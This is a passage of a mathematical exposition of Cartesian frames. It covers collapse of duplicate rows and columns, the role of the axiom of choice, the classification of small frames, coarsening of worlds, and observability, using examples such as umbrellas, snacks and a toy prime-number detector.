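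| **always off** | dark | dark |
| **on under cloud** | dark | lit |

This frame is biextensional, and there is a morphism from N to it that matches each sky with itself. If this morphism passed through X, its second part, from X to this frame, would also have to match each sky with itself. That part would then send X's option with row (lit dark) to an option with the same row, but this frame has no such option. So no biextensional frame is a best approximation to N, and the biextensional frames are not reflective among all frames. Exchanging rows and columns shows that they are not coreflective either.

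The reply was right in a weaker sense. If we treat homotopic morphisms as equal, the two morphisms from N to N̂ become one. Every frame also becomes isomorphic to its collapse, which is biextensional, so a reflection trivially exists.

### Merging rows and columns separately

The reader who had asked the question then proposed treating the two sides separately. Frames without repeated rows would be reflective, and frames without repeated columns would be coreflective. Both claims are correct and were known for Chu spaces well before Garrabrant's post. Barr's *The separated extensional Chu category* (1998) worked with both facts in a more general setting, and Giuli and Tholen's *A Topologist's View of Chu Spaces* (2007) proved them under somewhat weaker assumptions. For tables, the proofs are short.

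Write (Â, E) for the frame we get from C by merging only the repeated rows. Sending each option to its class and each state to itself gives a morphism m from C to (Â, E). Let (g, h) be any morphism from C to a frame D without repeated rows. We want exactly one morphism (p, q) from (Â, E) to D such that m followed by (p, q) is (g, h). The states force q = h, since m leaves them alone, and the options force p(â) = g(a). This definition of p makes sense because g sends duplicates to duplicates, and duplicate options of D are equal. The pair is a morphism because

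p(â)⋆f = g(a)⋆f = a·h(f) = â·h(f),

where the last product is an entry of (Â, E). So frames without repeated rows are reflective.

For the columns, let (A, Ê) be the frame we get by merging only the repeated columns. Fixing each option and sending each state to its class gives a morphism, now from (A, Ê) to C, because the backward function runs from E to Ê. Let (g, h) be a morphism to C from a frame D without repeated columns. To factor it through (A, Ê), we must keep g as the forward function and send the class of e to h(e). This is well defined because h sends duplicate states of C to duplicate states of D, and these are equal since D has no repeated columns. The result is a morphism because its equation is the original one, g(b)·e = b⋆h(e). There is therefore exactly one such factorisation, so frames without repeated columns are coreflective.

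To reach the collapse, we merge the rows of C and then the columns of the result. The two morphisms point towards each other and form what the reader called a zigzag:

C → (Â, E) ← Ĉ.

For K, the middle frame is the two-row, three-column table we got by deleting a row. N has no repeated rows, so the first arrow only changes its labels, and the second is the only morphism from N̂ to N. Both arrows of the zigzag are natural because defining them requires no choice of representatives. If (g, h) is a morphism from C to D, then (ĝ, h) is a morphism between the row-merged frames, and the squares connecting it to (g, h) and to (ĝ, ĥ) commute.

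The pair of functions that send options and states to their classes is a morphism from (A, Ê) to (Â, E), because its second function runs from E to Ê. Manzouri mistakenly lists the pair as a morphism from C to Ĉ, but this does not affect his proof that collapse is a functor.

We could also merge the columns first, which gives the zigzag C ← (A, Ê) → Ĉ and the same collapse. Barr shows that the order can matter when the options and states form spaces with extra structure. In his example, both sides are the space of infinite sequences whose absolute values have a finite sum, and the entry for two sequences is the sum of the products of their corresponding terms. Merging in that setting also adds limits, which enlarges the side we merge first and then leaves the other unchanged, so the two orders give different results.

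The zigzag gives the collapse functor a universal property. Suppose a functor Φ from the frames over W to another category turns every morphism that merges rows or columns into an isomorphism. Then Φ turns both arrows of the zigzag into isomorphisms, so Φ(C) is isomorphic to Φ(Ĉ). Because the zigzag is natural, the value of Φ at the induced morphism also determines its value at the original one. So Φ takes homotopic morphisms to the same morphism, and its values on biextensional frames determine all its other values up to isomorphism. For example, Φ can take each frame to its family of ensurable sets and each morphism to an inclusion between two such families. This functor meets the condition because merging duplicates leaves the family unchanged.

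### Vectors and rays

*Big Toy Models* contains an infinite example of merging rows, taken from quantum mechanics. A nonzero vector in a complex Hilbert space represents the state of a system, and each closed subspace represents a yes-or-no question about it. The table has a row for each vector and a column for each question, and its entries are the probabilities of the answer "yes". No two columns are equal, but two vectors have the same row exactly when one is a multiple of the other. Collapse therefore merges the rows of each vector and its nonzero multiples into one. Such a set of vectors is called a ray, and physicists already regard the rays as the system's pure states.

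The morphism from the table of vectors to the table of rays is natural, as it is whenever rows are merged. A morphism in the other direction has to pick a vector from each ray, and no natural choice exists. Multiplying every vector by −1 leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so it gives a self-map of the table of vectors that induces the identity on the rays but moves every vector we could have picked.

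When there are no natural representatives, we can still specify some explicitly in a finite-dimensional space, for example by fixing coordinates and picking the vector whose first nonzero coordinate is 1. For some infinite frames, however, even the existence of representatives depends on an axiom.

### Where the axiom of choice enters

The axiom of choice states that for any family of nonempty sets there is a function that picks one member from each. For finitely many sets, this follows from the other usual axioms of set theory, so our results for finite frames do not depend on the axiom. For infinite frames, we used it to show that every frame is homotopy equivalent to its collapse and that every morphism between collapses comes from a morphism between the original frames. We do not need it to construct induced morphisms or the zigzag.

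The first of these results requires the axiom of choice, because the axiom follows if every frame over every set W is homotopy equivalent to its collapse. The proof needs only frames with one row.

Let W be any family of nonempty, pairwise disjoint sets, so that each set is a world. Let the environment states be the members of these sets, and give the agent a single option, whose entry at a state e is the set that contains e. For example, if W consists of infinitely many pairs of socks, the states are the socks, and the entry at each sock is the pair it belongs to.

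Two states have the same column exactly when they belong to the same set, so the collapse has one state for each set in the family. By assumption the frame is homotopy equivalent to its collapse, so there is a morphism from the frame to the collapse, whose backward function sends each set in the family to one of the frame's states. By the morphism equation, the entry at that state is the set we started from, so the state is a member of that set. The backward function therefore picks one member from each set, as the axiom requires. If the sets in a family overlap, we first label each member with the set it comes from, so that the sets no longer overlap.

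The argument uses only the existence of a morphism from C to Ĉ, so without the axiom some frames have no morphism to their collapse.

One direction of the equivalence theorem holds without the axiom of choice. If C ≃ D, then the morphisms between C and D induce morphisms between Ĉ and D̂ whose round trips equal the identities, so Ĉ ≅ D̂, and no representatives have to be chosen. The converse needs the axiom, since applying it to C and Ĉ would give C ≃ Ĉ, which requires choosing representatives. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore rely on the axiom of choice, as most mathematicians do, when they remark that homotopy equivalence is provably the same as biextensional equivalence.

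Anyone who wants to avoid the axiom can define equivalence by comparing collapses, and can still describe it through morphisms by allowing longer zigzags. If Ĉ ≅ D̂, then the chain

C → (Â, E) ← Ĉ ≅ D̂ → (B̂, F) ← D

connects the two frames without picking a representative from any class. Conversely, merging rows or columns never changes the collapse, up to labels, so any two frames that such a chain connects have isomorphic collapses.

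## The smallest frames and how they are classified

The proof that collapse needs the axiom of choice used only frames with one option. Frames with at most one option or at most one environment state are simple enough to list completely, up to equivalence. Three of them contain no worlds. Each of the others is determined by its image and by which side, if either, has a choice.

### Three frames without worlds

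A table has no entries if it has no rows or no columns. Garrabrant names the three smallest cases. Null has no options and no environment states, 0 has no options and one environment state, and ⊤ has one option and no environment states.

By the equivalence theorem, no two of the three frames are equivalent, even though all three are blank when written out. None of them has duplicates, so each is its own collapse, and no two are isomorphic because their sets of options and states differ in size.

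The morphisms among them show the same thing. There is exactly one function from the empty set to any set, and no function from a nonempty set to the empty set. This settles all nine cases:

| Number of morphisms | to null | to 0 | to ⊤ |
|---|---|---|---|
| **from null** | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| **from 0** | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **from ⊤** | 0 | 0 | 1 |

There is no morphism from null to 0, because the backward function would have to send 0's one state to a state of null, which has none. There is also no morphism from ⊤ to null or 0, because the forward function would have to send ⊤'s option to an option of a frame that has none. In the other six cases both functions exist. The morphism equation then holds automatically, because it applies to an option of the first frame and a state of the second, and at least one of these is missing.

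So there are morphisms from 0 to null and from null to ⊤, but none back. The same reasoning gives exactly one morphism from 0 to each frame, and exactly one from each frame to ⊤. If we read morphisms as comparisons of strength, 0 has the weakest agent and ⊤ the strongest. The agent of 0 cannot ensure any set, not even W, because she has no options. The agent of ⊤ can ensure every set, including the empty one, because there is no environment state in which her option could fail. She counts as strong even though nothing can happen in her frame, because by convention a statement about every member of an empty set is true.

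Every other blank frame is equivalent to one of these three. If a frame has no options but several states, its columns are all empty and therefore identical, and merging them gives 0. If it has no states but several options, merging its rows gives ⊤.

Null is the least useful of the three. It has a morphism to another frame only if that frame has no states, and from another frame only if that frame has no options, so no morphism connects it to a frame that contains a world. Null also has to be excluded from a rule about sums of frames. The sum of two frames lets the agent choose which of the two to play in. The sum's options are those of both frames, and each of its states is a pair of states, one from each frame, that specifies how the environment responds to either choice. Garrabrant (2020) proves in *Controllables and Observables, Revisited* that if neither frame is null, the agent of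 the sum can ensure exactly the sets that at least one of the original agents can ensure.

Adding null to a frame with one option, one state and the entry w breaks the rule. The sum still has one option, but null has no state to pair with the first frame's state, so the sum is ⊤ and its agent can ensure everything. The first frame's agent could ensure only the sets that contain w, and null's agent could ensure nothing. Garrabrant suggests not thinking of null as a real frame. Adding 0 doesn't break the rule, because pairing each state with 0's single state leaves the first frame unchanged apart from labels.

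### One row or one column

For a set S of worlds, the frame 1_S has one option and one environment state for each world in S, and the entry at each state is that world. This is the bystander's frame, with the worlds restricted to S. She has no influence on what happens, but the environment has promised her that the world will be in S. Its dual, ⊥_S, has one environment state and one option for each world in S. Here the agent picks any world in S, and nothing can stop her. If S is all of W, the subscript is usually left out. For S = {w₀, w₁, w₂}, the two tables are

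| 1_S | w₀ | w₁ | w₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| **watch** | w₀ | w₁ | w₂ |

| ⊥_S | only state |
|---|---|
| **w₀** | w₀ |
| **w₁** | w₁ |
| **w₂** | w₂ |

In the umbrella example, 1 is the frame of a powerless bystander, and ⊥ is the frame in which the umbrella-carrier and the weather form a single agent.

Every frame with one option is equivalent to 1_S, where S is its image. If the only option is a, each column consists of the single world a·e, so two states are duplicates exactly when they give the same world. Sending the class of e to a·e therefore pairs the states of the collapse one to one with the worlds in S, which gives an isomorphism from the collapse to 1_S. By the same argument with rows and columns exchanged, every frame with one environment state is equivalent to ⊥_S, where S is again the image.

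For example, suppose a bystander watches a die roll and cares only whether the number is even or odd. Her frame has six states, which collapse to the two states of 1_{even, odd}. If she could set the die to any number, her six options would collapse to the two options of ⊥_{even, odd}.

The proof also works when the image is empty. In that case 1_S is ⊤ and ⊥_S is 0, so null is the only frame on our list outside the two families. The families overlap when S contains one world, because both frames then have one option, one state and the same entry. If S has two or more worlds, 1_S and ⊥_S are not equivalent, since 1_S has one row and ⊥_S has several.

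We can now count the classes. If W has k worlds, it has 2ᵏ subsets, which gives 2ᵏ frames of each kind. We subtract k for the frames that occur in both families and add 1 for null, for a total of

2·2ᵏ − k + 1.

For the four worlds of the umbrella example this is 29, and for two worlds it is 7.

### Rows and columns as morphisms

We used the frame 1_S earlier to show that morphisms preserve ensurable sets. A set S is ensurable in a frame C exactly when there is a morphism from 1_S to C. The chosen option of C determines the backward function, so there is one morphism for each option whose row lies in S. For the umbrella frame, there is one morphism from 1_{ur, us}, given by the option u, and two from 1. There is none from 1_{ur, nr}, because the agent cannot make it rain.

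Dually, C has one morphism to ⊥_S for each environment state whose column lies in S, so such a morphism exists exactly when the environment can ensure S. When S is all of W, every column lies in S, so the morphisms from C to ⊥ correspond exactly to C's environment states, as Garrabrant and colleagues note.

We can therefore recover the whole table from morphisms. Each morphism from 1 to C corresponds to an option a, and each morphism from C to ⊥ corresponds to a state e. Their composite is a morphism from 1 to ⊥, which corresponds to one world because each row of ⊥ contains a single world. The first morphism sends the bystander's option to a, and the second sends a to a·e, so the composite corresponds to the world a·e. In the umbrella frame, for example, composing the morphism for u with the morphism for rain gives the morphism for ur.

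### Ten frames over two worlds

The next simplest frames have two options and two states. Let W = {w₀, w₁}. We classify the frames over W whose collapse has at most two rows and two columns. We have already found the seven classes in which one side has at most one element, so we only need to find the collapsed tables with exactly two rows and two columns.

Such a table has two different rows, which we choose from (w₀ w₀), (w₀ w₁), (w₁ w₀) and (w₁ w₁). There are six ways to choose two of them. The pair (w₀ w₀) and (w₁ w₁) has two identical columns, so we discard it. The other five pairs all have different columns:

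- (w₀ w₀) and (w₀ w₁)
- (w₀ w₀) and (w₁ w₀)
- (w₁ w₁) and (w₁ w₀)
- (w₁ w₁) and (w₀ w₁)
- (w₀ w₁) and (w₁ w₀)

Swapping the columns turns the first pair into the second and the third into the fourth, and leaves the last pair unchanged, so there are three classes. The first is the handshake frame, in which w₁ requires both sides to offer a hand. The second is the handshake frame with the worlds exchanged. It can describe a room with two lamps, one controlled by each side, where w₁ means that the room is lit by at least one lamp. The third is the matching frame. No two of these are isomorphic, because w₁ occurs once in the first, three times in the second and twice in the third.

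The complete list has ten classes:

| Frame | Rows | Sets the agent can ensure | Sets the environment can ensure |
|---|---|---|---|
| **null** | none | none | none |
| **0** | none | none | all four |
| **⊤** | one, with no entries | all four | none |
| **1_{w₀}** | (w₀) | {w₀}, W | {w₀}, W |
| **1_{w₁}** | (w₁) | {w₁}, W | {w₁}, W |
| **1** | (w₀ w₁) | W | {w₀}, {w₁}, W |
| **⊥** | (w₀), (w₁) | {w₀}, {w₁}, W | W |
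| **matching** | (w₁ w₀), (w₀ w₁) | W | W |
| **handshake** | (w₀ w₀), (w₀ w₁) | {w₀}, W | {w₀}, W |
| **handshake, worlds exchanged** | (w₁ w₁), (w₁ w₀) | {w₁}, W | {w₁}, W |

Two published counts agree with this list. Sloane (2003), in *Number of equivalence classes of n X n (0,1)-matrices*, lists the same five two-by-two tables of 0s and 1s without repeated rows or columns, and treats tables as the same only if they differ just in row order. *Number of inequivalent n X n binary matrices*, an entry in the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS), includes tables with repeats and ignores the order of both rows and columns, which gives seven two-by-two tables. Three of these are the ones we just found. The other four have repeats and collapse to 1_{w₀}, 1_{w₁}, 1 and ⊥. So each of the seven classes that contain a world has exactly one two-by-two table, up to order.

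The sets that the two sides can ensure, together with the image, distinguish all ten classes. The image is needed only to separate 1_{w₀} from the handshake frame and 1_{w₁} from the version with the worlds exchanged. These properties no longer suffice for frames with three columns. For example, in the frame with rows (w₀ w₁ w₀) and (w₀ w₁ w₁), the agent can ensure only W, and the environment can ensure {w₀} with the first column and {w₁} with the second. The frame 1 has the same ensurable sets and the same image. But the new frame has no duplicate rows or columns and is larger than 1, so the two are not equivalent.

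### How large a collapsed frame can be

A collapsed frame with n options has at most |W|ⁿ environment states, where |W| is the number of worlds. Each state's column is one of the |W|ⁿ functions from options to worlds, and no two states have the same column. By the same argument, a collapsed frame with m environment states has at most |W|ᵐ options.

The bound covers the smallest cases as well. With no options it allows |W|⁰ = 1 state, which gives null and 0. With one option it allows one state for each world, as in 1. For two options and two worlds it allows four states, and the following frame has all of them:

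| | e₁ | e₂ | e₃ | e₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **a₁** | w₀ | w₀ | w₁ | w₁ |
| **a₂** | w₀ | w₁ | w₀ | w₁ |

Every collapsed frame with two options over these worlds comes from this one by deleting columns. We must keep at least one of e₂ and e₃, since otherwise the two rows would be the same. This leaves 12 of the 16 sets of columns. Swapping the rows exchanges e₂ and e₃ and leaves e₁ and e₄ unchanged. Four of the 12 sets contain both e₂ and e₃, so the swap doesn't change them, and the other eight form four pairs. This gives eight classes, including ⊥ and the three two-by-two frames.

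If there is only one world, the bound is 1 for any number of options or states, so every frame is equivalent to null, 0, ⊤ or the frame with a single entry. With two or more worlds, no finite list of classes is complete. For any number of options, the frame with one column for every function from options to worlds reaches the bound. Its rows all differ, because for any two options some function assigns them different worlds. Each number of options therefore gives a new class.

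The bound also limits how few environment states a collapsed frame can have for a given number of options. Over two worlds, nine states allow at most 512 distinct options and ten allow at most 1,024, so an agent with 1,000 distinct options needs at least ten states.

Even the frames with a morphism to one small frame can be too numerous to list. In the comments on Garrabrant's post, a reader tried to list all the frames with a morphism to a two-by-two frame with four different worlds, such as the umbrella frame. Garrabrant replied that there are infinitely many, even without duplicates. His method is to repeat rows and then add columns that tell the copies apart. With the umbrella worlds, his example becomes

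| | rain | sun | extra |
|---|---|---|---|
| **first copy of u** | ur | us | nr |
| **second copy of u** | ur | us | ns |
| **n** | nr | ns | ur |

The morphism to the umbrella frame sends both copies of u to u and n to n, and matches rain and sun with the columns of the same name. It doesn't use the extra column, so we can put any worlds there. The morphism therefore still exists if we make any number of copies of u and add enough columns to distinguish them all.

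## How the choice of worlds decides what is redundant

An extra environment state can tell two copies of an option apart. So can a more detailed description of the worlds, with the options and states left as they are. Garrabrant's example is an agent with two unrelated choices. She thinks about green or red, and she goes for a walk or stays home. The environment is either safe or has bears. If the worlds record all three facts, her frame contains eight different worlds:

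| | safe | bears |
|---|---|---|
| **green, home** | w₀ | w₁ |
| **green, walk** | w₂ | w₃ |
| **red, home** | w₄ | w₅ |
| **red, walk** | w₆ | w₇ |

This table has no duplicates. If the worlds do not record her thought, only four are left:

| | safe | bears |
|---|---|---|
| **green, home** | w₈ | w₉ |
| **green, walk** | w₁₀ | w₁₁ |
| **red, home** | w₈ | w₉ |
| **red, walk** | w₁₀ | w₁₁ |

Now the last two rows repeat the first two, and the frame collapses to a two-by-two table with the options "home" and "walk". Both frames describe the same walker, but she has four distinct options under the first choice of W and two under the second. The frames are not equivalent, since they have no world in common.

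Any of the three facts can be left out, which gives eight possible sets of worlds:

| What the worlds record | Distinct options | Distinct environment states |
|---|---|---|
| thought, walk and bears | 4 | 2 |
| walk and bears | 2 | 2 |
| thought and bears | 2 | 2 |
| thought and walk | 4 | 1 |
| walk | 2 | 1 |
| thought | 2 | 1 |
| bears | 1 | 2 |
| nothing | 1 | 1 |

If the worlds record only the bears, the walker's choices have no effect on which world results. If they record only her thought and her walk, her choices alone determine the world and the environment has no effect.

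Leaving out detail does not always create duplicates. Garrabrant also considers worlds that record the bears only when the agent goes for a walk and might meet them. Each "home" row then contains the same world twice, so only six of the eight worlds remain. But all the rows still differ from one another, and the columns still differ in the "walk" rows.

### Being less realist about options

Garrabrant concludes that we can be less realist about options and environment states, and care only about differences between worlds. A world can include facts about the agent, such as its thoughts, just as it can include bears, so we don't need a separate description of the agent and the environment. If a difference between two options matters, we can include it in the worlds, and their rows will differ.

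This answers the objection about the agent who can carry her umbrella in either hand. If the worlds specify which hand she uses, her two rows remain distinct.

This answer requires us to decide which differences between worlds to include, though. Garrabrant treats this as a modelling choice too, and gives the example of a room, where W could be the set of all its microphysical states or the much smaller set of all arrangements of the objects in it. A realist could reply that the walker was able to think about red whatever the modeller wrote down, and that worlds without thoughts omit one of her abilities. The mathematics doesn't refute this. It only lets us express any such disagreement as one about W, so we don't need a second standard for counting options.

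### Replacing worlds with coarser ones

Garrabrant's *Functors and Coarse Worlds* (2020) makes the step from one set of worlds to another precise. Let p be a function from W to V. For a frame C = (A, E, ·) over W, let p°(C) be the frame (A, E, ⋆) over V with

a⋆e = p(a·e).

p° keeps the rows and columns and applies p to every entry. If p is surjective, so that every element of V comes from some element of W, then V is a coarse version of W. Garrabrant and colleagues picture W as a plane divided into neighbourhoods, each of which becomes a single world of V. A proposition is true at the new world if it is true throughout the neighbourhood, and unsettled there if it is true in only part of the neighbourhood.

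Morphisms carry over unchanged. If (g, h) is a morphism from C to D, with ·₀ and ·₁ for their tables and ⋆₀ and ⋆₁ for the new ones, then for every option a of C and every state f of D,

g(a)⋆₁f = p(g(a)·₁f) = p(a·₀h(f)) = a⋆₀h(f).

So (g, h) is also a morphism from p°(C) to p°(D). Since p° does not alter the functions, it preserves identities and composites, which makes it a functor.

The map p° also preserves equivalence. Suppose the morphisms (g, h) from C to D and (j, k) from D to C make C and D equivalent. Then j(g(a))·₀e = a·₀e for every option a and state e of C. Applying p to both sides gives j(g(a))⋆₀e = a⋆₀e, so the composite p°(C) → p°(D) → p°(C) is also homotopic to the identity. The same argument works for the composite that starts at p°(D), so p°(C) ≃ p°(D).

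The converse fails. Compare the walker with someone who always thinks about green:

| | safe | bears |
|---|---|---|
| **green, home** | w₀ | w₁ |
| **green, walk** | w₂ | w₃ |

This frame is not equivalent to the walker's, because w₄ occurs only in hers. Let p be the function that drops the thought from the description of each world, sending w₀ and w₄ to w₈, w₁ and w₅ to w₉, and so on. After applying p°, both frames collapse to the table with rows (w₈ w₉) and (w₁₀ w₁₁), so the resulting frames are equivalent.

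Coarsening can add morphisms too. The walker's detailed frame has a different world in each of its eight cells, so its only self-map is the identity. Once p omits the thought, a self-map can send each of the four options to either itself or the other option with the same row, which gives 2⁴ = 16 self-maps.

What the agent can ensure changes much less. Take a set T of coarse worlds, and let S be the set of worlds in W that p maps into T. A row of C lies inside S exactly when the corresponding row of p°(C) lies inside T, so S is ensurable in C exactly when T is ensurable in p°(C). In both descriptions, the walker can ensure that she stays home. In the detailed frame, she can also ensure that she thinks about green, but no set of coarse worlds expresses this proposition.

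### Which fruit, or how good a snack

With the walker, coarsening merged options. In an example from Garrabrant and colleagues, it merges environment states. An agent can ask for chocolate or not. There may be only oranges or only apples, and either fruit may come with chocolate:

| | oranges | apples | oranges and chocolate | apples and chocolate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **ask for chocolate** | orange | apple | chocolate | chocolate |
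| **don't ask** | orange | apple | orange | apple |

The rows differ when there is chocolate, and the four columns are all different, so the frame is biextensional. Now suppose the agent enjoys either fruit at level 2 and chocolate at level 3. Let p send each snack to its level of enjoyment:

| | oranges | apples | oranges and chocolate | apples and chocolate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **ask for chocolate** | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
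| **don't ask** | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The type of fruit no longer makes a difference, and the frame collapses to

| | fruit only | fruit and chocolate |
|---|---|---|
| **ask for chocolate** | 2 | 3 |
| **don't ask** | 2 | 2 |

A different p would merge different states. For an agent with an apple allergy, we might record only whether the snack is an apple. The rows become (no, yes, no, no) and (no, yes, no, yes). "Oranges" and "oranges and chocolate" then have the same column, because the snack can't be an apple in either case. But "apples" and "apples and chocolate" remain distinct, since asking for chocolate avoids the apple only when chocolate is available.

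The payoff tables of game theory arise in the same way. In *Introduction to Cartesian Frames*, Garrabrant maps each world to a pair of numbers, its utility for the agent and its utility for the environment, and gets the normal form of a game. He admits that thinking of the environment as having a utility function is a bit odd.

Garrabrant and colleagues connect such changes of description to a problem raised by the statistician Leonard Savage. People make decisions using "small worlds", which contain only the acts, states and outcomes they have in mind. Savage asked what guarantees that the best act in a small world would still be best in a larger, more detailed one.

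Coarsening leaves the utility in each cell unchanged if the utility of every detailed world depends only on the coarse world that p sends it to. This holds for the snacks, because p is the agent's utility function. If utility also depends on details that p discards, options with identical coarse rows can differ in value. For example, a walker who finds red upsetting should not treat her two ways of staying home as one option. A frame contains no utilities unless we add them, so we cannot tell from the frame alone whether utility depends only on what p keeps.

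### Labels that remove every duplicate

We can always choose worlds detailed enough that nothing is redundant, as long as the frame has at least one option and at least one environment state. Given such a frame C = (A, E, ·) over W, we replace each entry a·e with the triple (a·e, a, e), which labels the world with the option and state that produced it. The new worlds are the elements of W × A × E.

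Two different options a and a′ now have different rows, because their entries in any column e have different labels, a and a′. Two different states have different columns for the same reason. The proof requires at least one column for comparing options and one row for comparing states. If there are no states, there are no entries to label, so any two options remain duplicates whatever W is.

Forgetting the labels coarsens the worlds and gives back C. So every frame with both sides nonempty is a coarse version of a frame without duplicate rows or columns, and whether two rows or two columns are redundant depends on the choice of worlds.

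Once the worlds have labels, we can also make any options and states we like redundant. We divide the options into groups in any way, do the same with the states, and let p send (w, a, e) to the pair (a's group, e's group). Two options then have the same row exactly when they are in the same group, and likewise for states and columns. The walker's eight worlds already determine her option and the state, so her example doesn't need the labels. There are 15 ways to group four options and 2 ways to group two states, so a suitable p can produce any of 30 patterns of redundancy, including the eight produced by the eight choices of recorded facts.

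Labelling every world with its option and state would defeat the purpose of having an equivalence relation, though. Suppose two frames C and D are equivalent after this labelling. Equivalent frames have the same image, and the image of the labelled C is the set of all triples (a·e, a, e), which lists C's options, its states and every entry of its table. So C and D are identical, down to the names of their options. At the other extreme, if p sends every world to the same place, all frames with at least one option and one state are equivalent.

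### From coarse worlds back to detailed ones

Suppose that p is surjective and we want to turn a frame over V into one over W. For each coarse world we need a detailed one to put in its place, and there may be several candidates. A function q from V to W makes a consistent choice if p(q(v)) = v for every v in V. (That such a function exists for every surjective p is another form of the axiom of choice.)

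Applying q° requires picking one q. For the walker's coarse frame, the q that always fills in a green thought gives two copies of each row of the frame of the person who always thinks about green, but choosing green over red is arbitrary. *Functors and Coarse Worlds* instead lets the environment choose q. Let Q be the set of all suitable functions q. The detailed version of C = (A, E, ·) has the same options as C. Its states are the pairs (e, q) with e in E and q in Q, and its entry for a and (e, q) is q(a·e).

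For the collapsed snack frame, with rows (2 3) and (2 2), there are two functions in Q. Both send 3 to chocolate, but one sends 2 to orange and the other sends it to apple. The detailed version is

| | fruit only, orange | fruit only, apple | fruit and chocolate, orange | fruit and chocolate, apple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **ask for chocolate** | orange | apple | chocolate | chocolate |
| **don't ask** | orange | apple | orange | apple |

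This is the original snack frame with new labels. If we apply p° again, we get the rows (2 2 3 3) and (2 2 2 2), where each column of the table we started from appears twice.

The same thing happens in general. Because p(q(a·e)) = a·e, column e of C reappears once for every q in Q. The extra columns are only copies, so the result is equivalent to C. But if Q has more than one member and C is a finite frame with at least one state, the result has more columns than C, so the two are not isomorphic. Refining and then coarsening therefore recovers C only up to equivalence.

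If we coarsen first and then refine, we may not get back even that far. The snack frame survives because the environment already controlled which fruit was available, but the walker controlled her own thoughts. Each of her four coarse worlds has a green version and a red one, so Q has 2⁴ = 16 functions. Applying the construction to her collapsed frame gives two options and 2 × 16 = 32 states. Within each kind of environment, safe or with bears, only the colours for "home" and "walk" in that environment matter, so there are four distinct columns for each kind and eight in total.

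Her original frame had four options and two states, and she could ensure that she thought about green. In the new frame she can't, because the environment picks the colour. Garrabrant points out that the construction breaks the symmetry between agent and environment.

### What a prime-number detector can observe

The choice of worlds also affects what an agent can observe. In Garrabrant's example, an AI receives a number and has to say whether it is prime. It has six strategies. It can compute the answer, which uses a lot of energy and makes it hot, and then answer correctly or incorrectly. It can say "prime" or "not prime" without thinking and stay cool. Or it can waste the energy and say "prime" or "not prime" regardless of the number.

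Each world records whether the number is prime (P) or not (N), whether the answer is accurate (A) or inaccurate (I), and whether the AI is hot (H) or cool (C):

| | prime | not prime |
|---|---|---|
| **compute, answer correctly** | PAH | NAH |
| **compute, answer incorrectly** | PIH | NIH |
| **say "prime", cool** | PAC | NIC |
| **say "not prime", cool** | PIC | NAC |
| **say "prime", hot** | PAH | NIH |
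| **say "not prime", hot** | PIH | NAH |

Garrabrant defines observation as the ability to carry out conditional policies. A set S of worlds is observable in a frame if, for any two options a₀ and a₁, there is an option a such that for every state e,

- if a·e is in S, then a·e = a₀·e;
- if a·e is not in S, then a·e = a₁·e.

The option a amounts to "do a₀ if S holds, and a₁ otherwise". a₀ and a₁ can be the same option, and a can then be that option too.

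This definition depends only on the entries of rows, so merging duplicates does not affect it. A duplicate row adds no new policy, and a duplicate column only repeats a condition.

An agent cannot observe anything that it can influence once the state is fixed. Suppose that in some column e, option b yields a world in S and option c yields a world outside S. To observe S, the agent would need an option a that carries out the policy "do c if S holds, and b otherwise". If a·e were in S, it would have to equal c·e, which is outside S. If a·e were outside S, it would have to equal b·e, which is in S. So no such option exists. If S is observable, every column must therefore lie entirely inside S or entirely outside it. Each of the AI's columns contains both hot and cool worlds, so the AI cannot observe whether it is hot.

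Let S be the set of worlds in which the number is prime. S passes this test, since the "prime" column lies inside S and the "not prime" column lies outside it, but S is still not observable. Let a₀ be the option of saying "prime" while cool, and a₁ the option of saying "not prime" while cool. The conditional policy would need the row (PAC NAC), answering correctly without getting hot. The only row that contains PAC has NIC as its other entry, so no option implements the policy.

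Half of the 36 ordered pairs of options can be combined. All 16 pairs of hot options can, because the four hot rows contain every combination of hot outcomes. None of the 16 pairs of a hot and a cool option can, because no row contains both a hot and a cool world. Of the four pairs of cool options, only the two that pair an option with itself can be combined.

Now let p forget the heat:

| | prime | not prime |
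|---|---|---|
| **compute, answer correctly** | PA | NA |
| **compute, answer incorrectly** | PI | NI |
| **say "prime", cool** | PA | NI |
| **say "not prime", cool** | PI | NA |
| **say "prime", hot** | PA | NI |
| **say "not prime", hot** | PI | NA |

The two ways of saying "prime" regardless of the number have become duplicates, and so have the two ways of saying "not prime". The other two strategies have no duplicates, so four distinct rows remain. These rows pair each of PA and PI with each of NA and NI. The agent can therefore follow any policy that depends on whether the number is prime, so {PA, PI} is observable.

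Garrabrant shows that if S is observable, the agent can be split into two parts, one that chooses what to do if S holds and one that chooses what to do if it doesn't. Every combination of their choices must be an option of the original agent. Without heat, each part has two possible outcomes, and the AI has all 2 × 2 = 4 combinations. With heat, each part has four, but the AI has only six of the 16 combinations.

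Removing the two cool options would also make primality observable, even in worlds that record heat, because only the four hot options would be left. Losing options can therefore let an agent observe more, but it never lets the agent ensure more.

Coarsening preserves every observable set that can still be described in terms of the coarse worlds. Let T be a set of coarse worlds and S the set of worlds that p sends into T. If S is observable, then so is T. This is because equal outcomes remain equal after we apply p, so an option that carries out a conditional policy on S also carries it out on T. The prime-number detector shows that the converse fails. By contrast, S is ensurable if and only if T is.

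Garrabrant explains the difference by noting that a conditional policy has to be indistinguishable from a₀ wherever S holds, and from a₁ wherever it doesn't. An agent following a rule usually differs internally from one doing the same thing unconditionally, in this case in the heat from its computation. The agent counts as observing S only relative to worlds that leave out this heat.

Fully labelled worlds, which record the option the agent chose, are the extreme case. Suppose the agent has at least two options, and one column lies inside S while another lies outside. To observe S, the agent would need an option that matches a₀ in the first column and a₁ in the second, for any choice of a₀ and a₁. That option would have to carry both labels, which is impossible when a₀ and a₁ differ. Such an agent can therefore observe only sets that contain every world in its image or none of them. The umbrella-carrier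 who looks out of the window can observe rain only because her worlds record whether she has an umbrella and not which policy led her to take it.

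## Which constructions and relations respect the equivalence

Coarsening the worlds preserves equivalence, so coarsening a frame and coarsening its collapse give equivalent results. For other constructions, which split an agent into parts, combine two frames, or take away some of an agent's options, we need to check that equivalent frames give equivalent results.

### A team that gains rows

Mia and Tom are planning dinner. They can have soup or curry at home, or they can go out to a café or a pub, and a friend may or may not join them. If we treat the two of them as one agent, their frame is

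| | friend comes | no friend |
|---|---|---|
| **soup** | soup for three | soup for two |
| **curry** | curry for three | curry for two |
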